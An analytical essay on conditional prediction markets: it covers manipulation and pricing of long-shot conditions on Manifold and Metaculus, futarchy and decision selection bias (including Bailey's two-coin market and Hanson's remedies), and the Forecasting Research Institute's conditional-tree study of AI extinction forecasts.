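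Metaculus's lack of a fee matters because an honest bet on Manifold can have an expected loss when the condition is unlikely. Metaculus's use of a median also makes manipulation harder. On Metaculus, 26 forecasters put Harris's chance of winning at 55% whether or not she chose Shapiro, which is much more believable than a double-digit gap. The branch in which she chose Shapiro was annulled, and the other resolved No. But Shapiro was a leading contender, so this pair is little evidence about long shots. The nuclear-threat pairs discussed earlier suggest that Metaculus forecasters may neglect an unlikely branch even when nobody is trying to manipulate it.

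### Dividing one price by another

Several proposals would avoid the N/A resolution. The simplest uses two ordinary markets, one on c and one on "c and U", which is called a conjunctive market. Dividing the conjunctive market's price by the price of c gives P(U|c). A market on the next vice president is close to a conjunctive market, because Whitmer could realistically get the job only if Harris chose her and won.

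Both markets resolve Yes or No whatever happens, so nobody gets a refund. But dividing by P(c) magnifies errors. If the conjunctive price is off by 2 points, the implied P(U|c) is off by 2/P(c) points. In the table, the true value is 44% in every row.

| Price of c | Correct price of "c and U" | Implied chance if that price is 2 points too low | Implied chance if it is 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
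| 50% | 22% | 40% | 48% |
| 25% | 11% | 36% | 52% |
| 10% | 4.4% | 24% | 64% |
| 4% | 1.76% | 0% (price cannot go below zero) | 94% |

Errors in the price of c also matter. With the conjunctive price at 1.76%, the implied conditional probability is 88% if c is priced at 2% and 29% if c is priced at 6%. The noise on Betfair probably arose this way, since it has separate markets for nominations and the presidency.

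Two-point errors can easily persist when prices are near zero. One reader imagined a trader who thinks that choosing Mark Kelly, a senator from Arizona, would halve Harris's chances, so the conjunctive price should be 2% rather than 4%. The trader can buy No shares at 0.96 that are worth 0.98 on average, but that returns only about 2% on mana tied up for several months, and the trader can probably do better elsewhere. So the price stays at 4%, and the implied chance of winning with Kelly stays at twice what the trader believes.

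A manipulator in a conjunctive market risks the whole stake, but the stake can be small. If Whitmer had a 2% chance, raising her implied figure from 38% to 44% would mean raising the conjunctive price from 0.76% to 0.88%. That would take about 9 mana with an automated market maker that keeps the product of its Yes and No shares constant and has as much liquidity as the Whitmer answer had. Losing all 9 mana is worse than losing 3 of 140, but 9 mana is worth only about one US cent.

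### Changing what a stake can buy

Other proposals keep the conditional bet and make it cheaper or easier to trade. Harris could choose only one running mate, so Manifold would refund the bets on every answer in her market except, at most, one. A trader who bets 100 mana on each of ten candidates ties up 1,000, although Manifold will return at least 900 of it, less fees. One reader suggested letting the same 100 mana back all ten bets.

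This would greatly reduce the cost of tied-up mana, but the bets would still lose mana unless Manifold also changed its fees. Suppose every answer is priced at 41% and the true figure is 44%. A 2% fee on each of ten 100-mana bets comes to 20 mana, while the one surviving bet has an expected gain of about 7. If Manifold charged a fee only on the surviving bet, the trader would expect to make about 5 mana. Including Whitmer would then add no extra fee, and traders would have a small reward for getting her price right, much as forecasters do on Metaculus.

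Another idea is to let people buy and sell N/A shares, which pay out if the market resolves N/A. The description of a Manifold market on whether the site would adopt them gives an example with a pool of 1,000 each of Yes, No and N/A shares. By default, a user who spends 100 mana on Yes gets about 190 Yes shares and 100 N/A shares. She receives about 190 mana if the market resolves Yes, nothing if No, and her original 100 if N/A. An experienced user could give up the refund and get about 274 Yes shares for the same 100 mana.

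Manifold would then never have to reverse a trade or take back a profit, and the price of N/A shares would show how likely the condition was to fail. One danger, according to the description, is that people who hold only N/A shares would have an extra reason to press for that resolution. The default bet would still return the stake when the condition failed, so a trader would have as little to gain as before from correcting the price of a long shot. In February 2025 traders gave the idea a 7% chance of adoption by the end of the year. In April 2026 Manifold's FAQ still described N/A as a reversal of trades.

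### One market for condition and outcome

Bolton Bailey (2025), in *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets*, proposes replacing separate conditional markets with one joint market, a small version of the combinatorial markets described earlier. For a choice between options A and B, the joint market has four kinds of share, each of which pays €1 in one case: A with a good outcome, A with a bad outcome, B with a good outcome, or B with a bad outcome. The price of the first kind divided by the total price of the first two gives the probability of a good outcome if A is chosen.

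A trader can still make a called-off bet. Suppose A and B are equally likely and each has a 50% chance of a good outcome, so every kind of share costs €0.25. A trader with €50 spends €25 on 50 of each kind of B share, which together return €50 if B is chosen. The other €25 buys 100 shares in A with a good outcome. This matches buying 100 Yes shares at €0.50 in an ordinary conditional market.

The difference appears when the trader wants to take a profit. Suppose the chance of a good outcome given A rises to 75%. To close the bet, the trader spends €25 on 25 more of each kind of B share and 100 shares in A with a bad outcome. The trader now has 75 of each kind of B share and 100 of each kind of A share. A complete set, with one share of every kind, is certain to pay €1, so the market can immediately redeem 75 sets for €75, which is everything the trader has put in.

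The trader is left with 25 shares of each A kind, which together pay €25 if A is chosen and nothing otherwise. The trader can keep them or sell them immediately for about €12.50. In an ordinary conditional market, the platform would have to hold the €25 profit until the choice was made, or risk having to recover money the trader had already spent.

This solves the problem of reversed trades, and the probabilities come from a single set of prices. It does not make correcting prices on long shots much more rewarding. Bailey acknowledges that an unlikely option could have less liquidity and suggests running separate market makers for the conditional bets if necessary.

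It also doesn't give a sure profit to someone who knows only that one option is better than another. A person might be confident that Shapiro would help Harris more than Whitmer without knowing whether either price was too high or too low. Bailey points out that such a person can still expect a profit if the market has the chances of the two choices right. They would buy shares in Harris winning given Shapiro and losing given Whitmer, in inverse proportion to the chance of each choice. With Shapiro at 68% and Whitmer at 2%, they would buy 34 Whitmer shares for every Shapiro share, and the Whitmer shares would almost certainly be refunded.

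A joint market would at least show the chance of the condition beside the conditional probability. The newsletter's author would have seen how unlikely Whitmer was to be chosen, alongside her conditional probability of 44%. Bailey worries that showing both numbers could discourage people from correcting the price, because they would realise that doing so was unprofitable. But without both numbers, the market relies on traders who have not realised that they are likely to lose money.

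## The 2025 Manifold coin market: when a conditional price misstates an effect

Even if traders corrected every price, a conditional market would give only P(U|c). Someone deciding whether to bring c about needs the probability of U if they did, which statisticians write P(U|do(c)). The two can differ widely. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a June 2025 post by the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, illustrates this with vitamin D. People with high levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D might lower the risk of death a little.

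Conditional markets have the same problem. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), Dynomight looked at a play-money market on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Traders put the chance at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and the prices of related markets implied 5.4% if it did not. Much of the gap probably reflected the danger of NATO and Russian planes fighting each other. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and therefore more likely to do other dangerous things, such as sending tanks.

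If the condition comes early and the outcome late, U can't have caused c, but the two can still share a common cause. In another of Dynomight's examples, a billionaire has bought a company and is rumoured to hate its chief executive. If the billionaire fires the chief executive next month, the rumours are probably true, and the billionaire may wreck the company out of spite. Traders should therefore expect a lower share price if the chief executive is fired, even if the chief executive is terrible.

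### Letting the prices decide

Futarchy, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed, is a form of government in which voters choose the goals and conditional markets determine the policies. If officials adopt whichever policy has the higher price, their moods and private information no longer affect the choice. This gives some reason to hope that the prices would show what each policy would cause.

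Dynomight argues that they would not, starting with a bent coin that a buyer thinks has a 40% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents to the buyer. Suppose the seller will first scan the coin and refund the buyer if the chance of heads is below 50%. If the buyer thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, the bet will go ahead only in the 60% case. The contract is now worth 60 cents, although the buyer's estimate for the coin is still 40%.

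A market's final price can provide the same kind of information as the scanner. If the bet goes ahead only when that price is above 50 cents, a high price suggests that other traders have learned something good about the coin. The buyer should therefore pay more than 40 cents, though Dynomight guessed that the premium would usually be less than 10 cents.

One reader objected that this reasoning fails for whoever pushes the price over the threshold. A trader who accidentally bids the 40% coin up to 51 cents with five minutes left knows that nobody has discovered anything, and should sell. The objection is right about bids that decide the outcome, but it is weaker earlier, when a trader can reasonably expect others to learn more before the market closes.

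Dynomight's next example shows that the prices can also rank the options wrongly. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever has the higher price and refund bets on the other. A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader should pay more for B. If other people discover that B always lands heads, its price will rise and the bet will win. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will fall and the trader will get a refund.

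Dynomight also offers a theorem that changing the payouts cannot make traders bet their true beliefs. It covers any market that refunds everyone if the final price is below some threshold, and otherwise pays according to a formula based on the trader's stake, the final price and the outcome. Suppose two traders agree that the price has a 50% chance of clearing the threshold, and agree about everything that would happen if it does, including an 80% chance that the policy succeeds. If the price falls short, one thinks the policy would have had a 60% chance of success and the other thinks 20%. Their overall estimates of the policy's chance of success are therefore 70% and 50%. But they disagree only about cases in which they get their money back, so they will bet identically under any such formula.

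The original proof assumed only that the two traders expected the same average outcome above the threshold. A reader, Baram Sosis, prompted a correction that requires them to agree on the whole joint distribution of price and outcome, because the payout can depend on both. With that change the theorem holds, but it does not show that the market must rank policies wrongly, and futarchy needs only the right ranking to choose a policy. The theorem also assumes that nobody ever settles bets on a low-priced policy, an assumption that some of the remedies below drop.

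Dynomight believes the theorem is new but credits others with the main point. Anders_H made that point in full generality on LessWrong in 2015. Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the outcome you would expect if you learned that you had taken it. philh made a similar argument in 2024.

### Bailey's market

Bolton Bailey, who proposed the joint markets described earlier, turned the two coins into a real Manifold market. Bailey also revealed the true nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closed, so traders no longer had to guess whether anyone would find out.

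To see what a share in B was worth, let m be its price and let k be the chance that B's market is cancelled if B is all tails. Assume that Bailey will certainly flip B if it is all heads. A share that pays $1 for heads then returns:

| B's true nature | What happens to B | Chance | Share returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | Flipped | 0.59 | 1 |
| All tails | Cancelled | 0.41k | m |
| All tails | Flipped anyway | 0.41(1 − k) | 0 |

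A trader breaks even when the price equals the average return:

m = 0.59 + 0.41km, so m = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41k).

A share in A is worth 60 cents regardless of k, because nothing that traders learn about B changes A's chance of landing heads. The price of B depends heavily on k:

| Chance of cancellation if B is all tails (k) | Break-even price of B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 59 cents |
| 4% | 60 cents |
| 50% | 74 cents |
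| 84% | 90 cents |
| 100% | $1 |

So even a 4% chance of cancellation is enough to bring B level with A.

Traders quickly pushed B up to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025), in Manifold's newsletter. If they expected to break even at that price, they thought B's market had about an 84% chance of being cancelled if the coin was all tails. Their estimate may have been higher, because even someone certain of a refund could expect a return of only 6.6% from buying at 90%, and may have had better uses for the mana.

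Traders' 90% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of heads given that Bailey flipped B. Out of 100 equally likely cases, B is all heads in 59 and all tails in 41. With k at 84%, Manifold cancels B's market in about 34 of the 41, so Bailey flips B in about 66 cases and gets heads in 59, or about 90%. If Bailey had simply decided to flip B, the chance of heads would still have been 59%.

This also explains why a second user's derivative markets on both coins failed to fix the price. The large gap between the coins remained, and nobody had a financial reason to close it. With k at 84%, a trader who sold B at 60 cents would have lost about 20 cents a share on average. The derivative markets could change that only by changing what a share in B would pay.

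Bailey revealed that the coin was all heads. B kept the higher price, its market was not cancelled, and people who had bought at 90 cents made a profit. Dynomight, who reported the results on 14 August, had predicted the price correctly. But nobody learned what would have happened to B's price if the coin had been all tails, which was the more interesting case.

Traders would not necessarily have pushed B's price below A's in that case. Anyone who sold B after the reveal would have profited only if Bailey still flipped it, so these sellers would have wanted the price to stay just above A's. People who already held shares in B would have wanted it to fall below A's to get their money back. The value of k depended on which group won, and a single run that came up heads was not enough to measure it.

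The final choice was still a good one. Learning which kind of coin B is and then flipping the better coin gives heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, or 83.6%, compared with 60% for always choosing A. Dynomight accepted that the prices reflected causal effects by the time the market closed, so only someone who acted on the earlier prices would have chosen the wrong coin.

Dynomight therefore proposed a second version in which the wrong price could last until the decision. The organiser keeps B's nature secret and draws a number from 1 to 30 each day. On a 1, the organiser settles the markets immediately. On a 2, the organiser reveals B's nature, and on any other number nothing happens. Settlement and the reveal are equally likely to come first, so k is 50% and B is worth 74 cents. If settlement comes first, the organiser flips B, the worse coin.

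That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could easily be larger. If A landed heads 73% of the time, B would still be worth 74 cents before the reveal, and the organiser would lower the chance of heads by 14 points by flipping B instead of A.

### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agreed that both versions push the price of B far above 59 cents, and that relying on such prices for a decision would be a mistake. He calls the problem decision selection bias. It arises only when traders set a price, information then arrives, and someone then makes a decision that the information may influence. He advised avoiding that sequence. If nobody can learn anything about B before the choice, k is zero, B is worth 59 cents, and A wins.

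Hanson recalls discussing the problem in a talk in October 1999, and his June 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, include "decision selection bias" in a list of potential problems. He published remedies in two papers in 2006.

In Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias*, the example is a board deciding whether to dump a chief executive. The board knows exactly what the company would be worth either way, while traders know only the range of possibilities. A simpler version has two equally likely situations:

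| Situation | Share price if kept | Share price if dumped | Board's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $60 | $70 | Dump |
| Second | $80 | $78 | Keep |
| Average | $70 | $74 | |

Traders know that the board will dump the chief executive only in the first situation, so they price the shares at $70 if it does and $80 if it does not. Dumping is better by $4 on average, but the prices seem to favour keeping the chief executive by $10. A shareholder who took the prices as a judgement on the chief executive would be badly misled. The board does not need the market's advice here because it already knows which situation it is in.

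Hanson designed his own example as a worst case, and he reports that the problem was rare when he tried other correlations between the two share prices. This is somewhat reassuring, but how often the problem occurs in practice depends on how much decision makers know that traders do not, and we cannot learn that by varying the correlations.

One of his remedies is to let insiders trade, or to publish what they know. If board members traded before the decision, the prices would move towards $60 and $70 in the first situation and towards $80 and $78 in the second, which would give the right answer in both. How well this works depends on the insiders' incentives. Someone who will lose their job if the chief executive leaves may well prefer to distort the price.

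Another remedy is to announce the time of the decision in advance and decide immediately after measuring the price. Hanson suggests measuring prices over a short period known in advance, and paying more for information just before it starts so that any news comes out in time. This seems the most practical remedy for an organisation that controls its own timetable, but it means that everyone should ignore the market's earlier prices, including those that journalists would quote in the preceding weeks.

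In Dynomight's second version, nobody knows when the decision will come. Hanson would handle such cases by adding an option to wait. Just before each possible decision time, traders would price three options: flip A, flip B or decide later. A would trade at 60 cents and B at 59 cents, since no information could arrive between the price and the flip. Waiting for the reveal would be worth about 84 cents if delay cost nothing, so the organiser should wait. The disadvantage is that this requires many markets instead of one. With thirty possible decision dates, most of the options to act would be unlikely to be chosen, and traders would have little reason to price them carefully.

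### Making some decisions at random

A randomised trial removes confounding because a coin toss decides who gets the treatment. Decision makers can remove it from a conditional market by sometimes deciding at random too. In Hanson's version, they roll two dice, and if both show a one, they toss a coin to decide whether to change the policy. The useful prices are conditional on both the double one and the result of the toss. Dynomight suggested a 20-sided die in 2022. If it lands on 1 to 19, everybody gets a refund and the decision maker can do anything, including following the prices. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides.

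This gives causal estimates, because bets count only when the decision didn't depend on anyone's information. But it also makes every condition unlikely. With Hanson's dice, each option has a 1 in 72 chance of being the one that counts, so the trader from the first section, who expected to make 500 mana on an ordinary market, would expect to make about 7.

*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a reply to Dynomight, goes further and proposes refunding bets 99.9% of the time. (EDT is evidential decision theory.) To keep traders interested, someone prepared to spend $10,000 subsidising an ordinary market would instead offer $10 million, which they would pay only one time in a thousand. An insurer could take on that risk for slightly more than $10,000.

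Readers pointed out that traders would still have to tie up a lot of money in bets that would almost always be refunded. One sensibly suggested running 1,000 markets on different questions, settling one at random, and letting traders use the same money in all of them. Dynomight's 2022 post proposed a similar plan for research funding, in which a funder would open markets on the results of a hundred proposed trials, fund 5% of them at random, and use the prices to decide which others to fund.

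Manipulation is harder to deal with. Suppose a contractor wants a government contract, and officials follow the higher price 80% of the time when the bets do not count. If the bets count only 1% of the time, and half of those cases go against the contractor, it could risk almost 160 times the contract's value on a false price and still profit on average. Other traders could make money by betting against the contractor, but they would need to stake similar sums for a 0.5% chance of a profit. Large subsidies or shared stakes would help, but nobody seems to have tested whether they would help enough.

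Randomising also does much less harm with some decisions than others. Hanson thinks occasionally cancelling a good change would do less harm than adopting a bad one, so he suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. A reader asked whether the bets would have to depend on the random rejection specifically, and it seems they would. Suppose the market favours 50 of 100 proposals. Random rejection removes 2 or 3 of those, and the 50 that the market doesn't favour fail in the usual way. A price conditional on rejection of any kind would therefore still mostly reflect the proposals that traders disliked.

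A decision maker can also make good options more likely to be chosen without biasing the prices. Dynomight's example is a blog that reads appeals from banned commenters only if traders give them more than a 25% chance of success. A trader who thinks an appeal is overpriced at 30% has little reason to bet against it, because if other traders come to agree, the price will fall below 25% and the bet will be refunded. Dynomight's solution is to read one in ten of the low-priced appeals and make the bets on those ten times larger. Traders' expected winnings are then the same whether the final price is above or below 25%.

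None of this helps when someone else makes the decision. A person who fears a lawsuit from Apple can't make Apple decide at random whether to sue, and Dynomight hoped NATO would not randomise its no-fly zones.

Scott Alexander's *Mantic Monday* of January 2026 suggests an alternative to randomising. He imagines an election in which there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil beforehand. Economic growth would be 3 points higher under the Democrat whether or not that happens. But an oil strike would raise growth by 5 points under either candidate and give the Republican a 90% chance of winning instead of 50%. The conditional forecasts are therefore 5.3% growth under the Democrat and 3.9% under the Republican, a gap of 1.4 points when the true effect is 3.

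Alexander would add a second pair of markets, where people bet now on the first pair's prices on the day before the election. Traders will know about the oil by then, so those prices will differ by 3 points in either case. Today's forecasts of those prices are 6.25% and 3.25%, which gives the right gap. He notes that the method can still fail if voters act on something that traders still don't know on the last day.

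The method also depends on the later prices being accurate, which is doubtful when the decision is almost settled. In Bailey's market, a bet on B's closing price would be worth 59 cents if B closed at $1 after an all-heads reveal and at zero after an all-tails one. But once B fell below 60 cents after an all-tails reveal, everyone would expect a refund, so nobody would gain by selling B down further. If B's price stayed at 55 cents, the bet on its closing price would be worth about 82 cents, and B would again look better than A. Alexander's election avoids this problem because either candidate can still win on the last day.

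### Is the example too artificial?

Dynomight thought the coin market showed that futarchy does not work in general, and that its supporters must spell out the extra assumptions they need. Manifold agreed in its newsletter that the price was misleading but compared the problem to gerrymandering. A party with 40% of the vote can win six of ten districts if someone draws the boundaries cleverly, and most people would call that a problem for republics to guard against, not proof that republics cannot work.

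The newsletter argued that the coin market depended on three unusual features: traders knew the exact odds, one option's true nature was revealed before the market closed, and prices alone determined the decision. The first is unnecessary because the bias would be much the same if traders merely thought B was a gamble with about a 59% chance of paying off. Nor is the third needed, since Hanson's board creates the bias without looking at the market.

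The remaining condition is the arrival of information, which is also Hanson's condition. Dramatic reveals 24 hours before a decision are rare, but officials usually learn something between the first public forecast and the final decision, often in private. The size of the bias depends on how much they learn and how far it would change their minds. A risky policy that they can study before committing to it will look better than it should, much as B did.

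The newsletter also described an experiment that seemed to favour futarchy. A Manifold user, Tumbles, played rock paper scissors against the site's traders. In each round, Tumbles secretly chose a move and then opened a market with one option for each move the traders could make. At 4:20 pm the option with the highest price became the traders' move, and the other two resolved N/A. The chosen option stayed open and paid out according to whether the traders won the best-of-seven match.

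Tumbles could bet early in each round, but not in the last 12 hours, and could therefore use inside knowledge to mislead the traders. Tumbles also sent each move to a trusted former user and posted it in encoded form, which let others check for cheating. The traders won 4–3.

The newsletter doubted that this was a meaningful test, with good reason. Traders choosing at random would win such a match half the time, and a sequence of four wins and three losses is only 6% more likely for traders who win 60% of decisive rounds than for traders who are guessing. The match is also weak evidence about decision selection bias, because nobody was due to reveal Tumbles's move between the final price and the traders' choice. It mainly tested whether someone with inside information could manipulate the market, and Tumbles did not clearly succeed.

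### Could traders create the bias themselves?

In 2026 a critic on LessWrong argued that Hanson's remedies would fail because traders' beliefs about what a decision signifies could be enough to cause the bias, even without a trick coin or a secretive board. The critic's example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would be a slight waste of money, but people might expect a market to approve it only when the economy is strong.

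Suppose national welfare will be 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely, and the statue lowers it by 2. If approval has an 80% chance in good times and a 20% chance in bad times, expected welfare is 88 given approval and 60 given rejection. Anyone following the prices would build the statue. A helpful bailout could be rejected, because approving one might suggest that a crisis is coming.

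The critic says that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If traders associate the statue with good times, traders who privately expect good times will buy the shares that pay out if the statue is approved, and their purchases make approval more likely. The association would then be true, and nobody could make money by betting against it.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that approval is linked to good times. That link is hard to sustain if the city really bases its decision on the prices. If the prices always favoured the statue, the city would build it in bad times too, and approval would no longer be a sign of prosperity. The link can survive only if approval still depends on information that the prices have not already made public. If the final decision were well timed, traders could already see from the prices most of what others believed about the economy, and approval would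 tell them little more.

The argument is stronger when information is scattered and markets are thin, because final prices then leave out much of that information. The critic points out that people would most want a market's help in these same cases. No experiment has yet shown how large the effect would be, and Hanson says that theory has limits and hopes to run laboratory tests. It goes well beyond the evidence to claim, as the critic does, that futarchy is bound to fail, or to claim that announcing the time of a decision is enough to make futarchy safe.

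### Which ordinary questions are affected

Any conditional question can mislead someone who reads it as a claim about cause and effect, even if forecasters answer it perfectly. This includes the Metaculus pairs on Bing's market share and on nuclear threats over Taiwan. Someone deciding whether to bring about the condition has to work out separately how much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from common causes of the condition and the outcome.

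Decision selection bias is a narrower problem, which matters when people use the price to help decide whether c will happen. The pairs about threats of nuclear war do not have this problem, because nobody consults Metaculus when deciding whether to make such a threat, but the running-mate market could have had it. Suppose Harris had a 44% chance of winning with a running mate who made no difference. Shapiro was equally likely to add 4 points or subtract 4, and she would learn which from private polling before she chose. Traders who expected her to pick him only if the polls were good should have priced her chance of winning with him at 48%. A campaign adviser who read that as a 4-point advantage would have been wrong, since choosing him without the polling would have made no difference on average.

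## How the Forecasting Research Institute built conditional trees about AI extinction

Users of Metaculus and Manifold mostly choose conditions for their forecasts based on what interests them. From May 2022 to October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more systematic approach, asking experts on AI risk which nearer events would most change their minds about whether AI will cause human extinction. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe the study in *Conditional Trees* and argue that earlier research had concentrated on finding accurate forecasters and making forecasts more accurate, with comparatively little work on choosing the questions.

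The institute had faced this problem in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which forecasters estimated threats to humanity. Experts' comments improved the draft questions but did not show which ones were the most informative.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had proposed conditional trees as a remedy. Their example of a good tree starts with the question of whether AI will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030. If it does, the chance that the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045 is 45%, compared with 10% if it does not. Their bad tree starts with whether the Boston Red Sox will win the 2030 World Series, and the chance of such growth is 15% either way.

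Karger and colleagues suggested grading such questions by dividing the gap between forecasters' average answers on the two branches by the typical spread of answers within a branch. A question scores well if its answer would change forecasters' estimates a lot and bring them closer together. They warned that this ratio ignores how likely the event is. For example, a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the danger of extinction but is too unlikely to be a useful question, while naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely but barely raise it. The institute's later measure, the value of information, takes the event's probability into account.

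### The ultimate question and the people who answered it

The ultimate question was whether the human population will fall below 5,000 at any time before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. The institute took this definition from its tournament. AI counts as a cause if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without its substantial involvement in the preceding year, so a plague that people designed with AI's help could qualify. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of humanity would not qualify, because about 800,000 people would survive.

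The institute wanted interviewees from four groups: people who put the risk of AI extinction above or below 10%, and, within each, people who expected transformative AI in less or more than 30 years. It started with people its funders and contacts recommended, who then suggested others. Of the 21 experts it interviewed, 13 put the risk above 10% and one put it below 1%. The median estimate among experts in the earlier tournament was 3%. To offset the skew toward high estimates, the institute also interviewed three superforecasters, generalists with outstanding records on short-term questions, who all put the risk below 10%.

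McCaslin and colleagues reasonably say they did not need a representative sample to test the method, but the sample still influenced which questions they got. Few of the interviewees seem to have expected powerful AI soon and thought it would be safe. People with that view might have proposed quite different signs to watch for.

### The interview

Each interview was one-to-one and lasted about an hour. The interviewer spent up to ten minutes explaining conditional trees and mentioned a $1,000 prize for anyone whose interview produced one of the highest-value questions. The interviewee then gave an initial forecast on the ultimate question. Many hesitated because they had thought a lot about extinction but less about its probability by a particular date.

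Next, the interviewer asked for an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by 2030 and would raise that forecast the most. After several minutes of brainstorming, the interviewee picked the best idea, or joined several with "and" or "or", and added some detail. The interviewee then forecast extinction again, assuming the event had happened. The interviewer drew the growing tree on a shared screen, and the two repeated the exercise for 2050 and 2070.

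In one interviewee's path, AI systems would lock many people out of some important part of life by 2030. By 2050, AI systems would cause deaths and governments would respond inadequately. By 2070, nobody would have built an aligned AGI, meaning an AI with broad human-level abilities that reliably does what people intend.

The interviewers soon found that 2030, 2050 and 2070 did not suit people who expected AI to advance quickly, so they let interviewees choose their own dates. If someone's initial forecast was very high, the interviewer sometimes asked for events that would lower it.

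The 10% minimum was meant to exclude unlikely events, but it could apply to an event's probability given the previous crux. If each of three successive events has a 10% chance given the one before, the chance of all three happening is only 0.1%. Interviewees also tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events rather than duller, more likely ones, and the institute thinks its technique may have encouraged this.

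On average, a crux multiplied the interviewee's forecast of extinction by 1.89. But the interviewers did not ask how likely the crux was, which they later regretted. Without that probability, nobody can say what the interviewee's forecast should be if the crux does not occur. For example, an interviewee might start at 10% and move to 20% if the crux occurred. If it does not occur, the forecast should fall to 8.9% if the crux had a 10% chance, and to zero if it had a 50% chance.

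### Turning a worry into a resolvable question

Few of the experts had much practice writing resolution criteria, so the institute's own team wrote them. One person drafted several versions of each question, colleagues commented, and the original interviewer made the final decision. The team considered how much of the expert's idea each version captured, which events it might wrongly count or miss, whether anyone could establish the facts, and how much effort it would take to read. They also adjusted thresholds or dropped conditions when a question seemed almost certain to resolve one way.

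The first crux on the path above became the "administrative disempowerment warning shot". It resolves Yes if AI systems do any of the following by 2030:

| What AI systems do | Threshold | Comparison given to forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze assets | At least 1% of a country's people, or assets worth 0.5% of GDP, for a year | UK banks froze nearly 800,000 accounts in 2019/20 |
| Prevent voting | At least 5% of voting-age citizens, in a liberal democracy's national election | Felony convictions disenfranchise about 2.5% of voting-age Americans |
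| Restrict travel | More than 3% of residents for three months | The US No Fly List had 81,000 people in 2016 |
| Restrict internet access | More than 10% of the population for three months | None |
| Legally restrict housing or jobs | More than 5% of citizens for a year | About 0.2% of Americans are on a sex offender registry |

The comparisons help forecasters judge how far each threshold is from present practice. The travel threshold is more than 100 times the share of Americans on the No Fly List. But events that have little to do with the original worry can still meet the criteria. Losing access to part of the internet is enough for the internet condition, so a faulty AI age check that shut a tenth of a country's people out of some legal websites for three months would arguably count.

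The expert had also specified that the response would be inadequate, such as a clumsy workaround or "security theater". The writers left this out, which made the question simpler and more likely to resolve Yes. It may also have changed what a Yes would imply about the risk of extinction, because a government handling a mass lockout badly is a bad sign, but a lockout that frightens governments into regulating AI well could reduce the risk.

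A reader of the institute's summary raised this possibility and asked why experts had still judged extinction more likely after the warning shot. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast on each question, and that they may not have expected this kind of incident to provoke a useful reaction. It added that in a separate project, a group with many of the same people thought warning shots that killed many people or did heavy damage would lower the risk. The wording of a crux can therefore matter a great deal, and the condition omitted from this one was probably important.

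The question about AI-caused deaths kept its equivalent condition. The question requires AI systems to kill more than a million people within a year without any human intending it. A panel of experts must then find, within two years, that the world's response has cut the chance of a similar disaster by less than 10%. Keeping the condition brings the question closer to what the expert had in mind, but forecasters have to predict a disaster, the reaction to it and a panel's opinion of the reaction.

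### Screening 75 questions in a minute each

The interviews produced 75 questions. The writers never finished wording 15 of them, in three cases because the questions were too similar to others. Judging the full set at 20 minutes a question would have taken each forecaster 25 hours, so the institute asked eight superforecasters for snap judgements of P(c) and P(U|c), at about a minute a question.

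Five colleagues and collaborators who knew the experts' views well stood in for them. The stand-ins ranked their ten favourite questions for each period and gave quick forecasts only for those.

The institute then chose 13 questions for a longer survey. Nine were tree questions that had done well with one or both groups or seemed likely to narrow the disagreement between them. To check the screening, the institute picked two more at random from questions that both groups had ranked in the bottom half. The last two were popular AI questions from Metaculus.

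The screening was unreliable. When the same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question two months later, their new ratings of the 2030 questions had a correlation of only 0.03 with their one-minute ratings. News during those two months and changes to some of the wording may explain part of this. For the questions with later dates, the correlation was 0.99, but probably largely because one forecaster rated a single question very high. On the four lowest-rated of these questions, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.4.

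In the one-minute round, every superforecaster's answers implied that a question about revenue from deep learning was uninformative, yet it came second among the 2030 questions in the longer survey. It passed the screening only because the stand-ins had ranked it first. The question about a million deaths failed the screening, but the institute added it to a later survey, where it received the highest average rating. The institute had ranked questions by the superforecasters' median one-minute rating, which probably counted against the question about deaths, because one person found it extremely informative and the others did not.

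The stand-ins' rankings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' ratings for the 2030 questions and agreed only moderately with them for later dates. Experts gave the second-highest rating for 2030 to a question about AI systems buying goods on their own, which was one of the two random picks from the bottom half. These correlations are uncertain because so few experts rated each question, but the institute may well have discarded questions that the experts would have preferred to the ones it kept.

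### The coherence check

In the longer survey, the superforecasters answered all 13 questions, which takes over four hours at the suggested pace. They had recently finished a long debate project with people worried about AI. Eleven experts each answered three or six randomly chosen questions.

Everyone forecast the ultimate question first, then gave P(c) and P(U|c) for each crux. P(U|not c) follows from these by the law of total probability. After each crux, the survey software checked that

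P(U) > P(U|c)P(c).

This is the ceiling on P(U|c) described earlier, rearranged. If a forecaster put extinction at 0.2% and a crux at 10%, her probability of extinction given the crux could be at most 2%, and the software prompted her to revise any higher answer. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often exceeded the ceiling at first, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. The software prompted only once per question, and the institute contacted anyone whose answers were still incoherent at the end.

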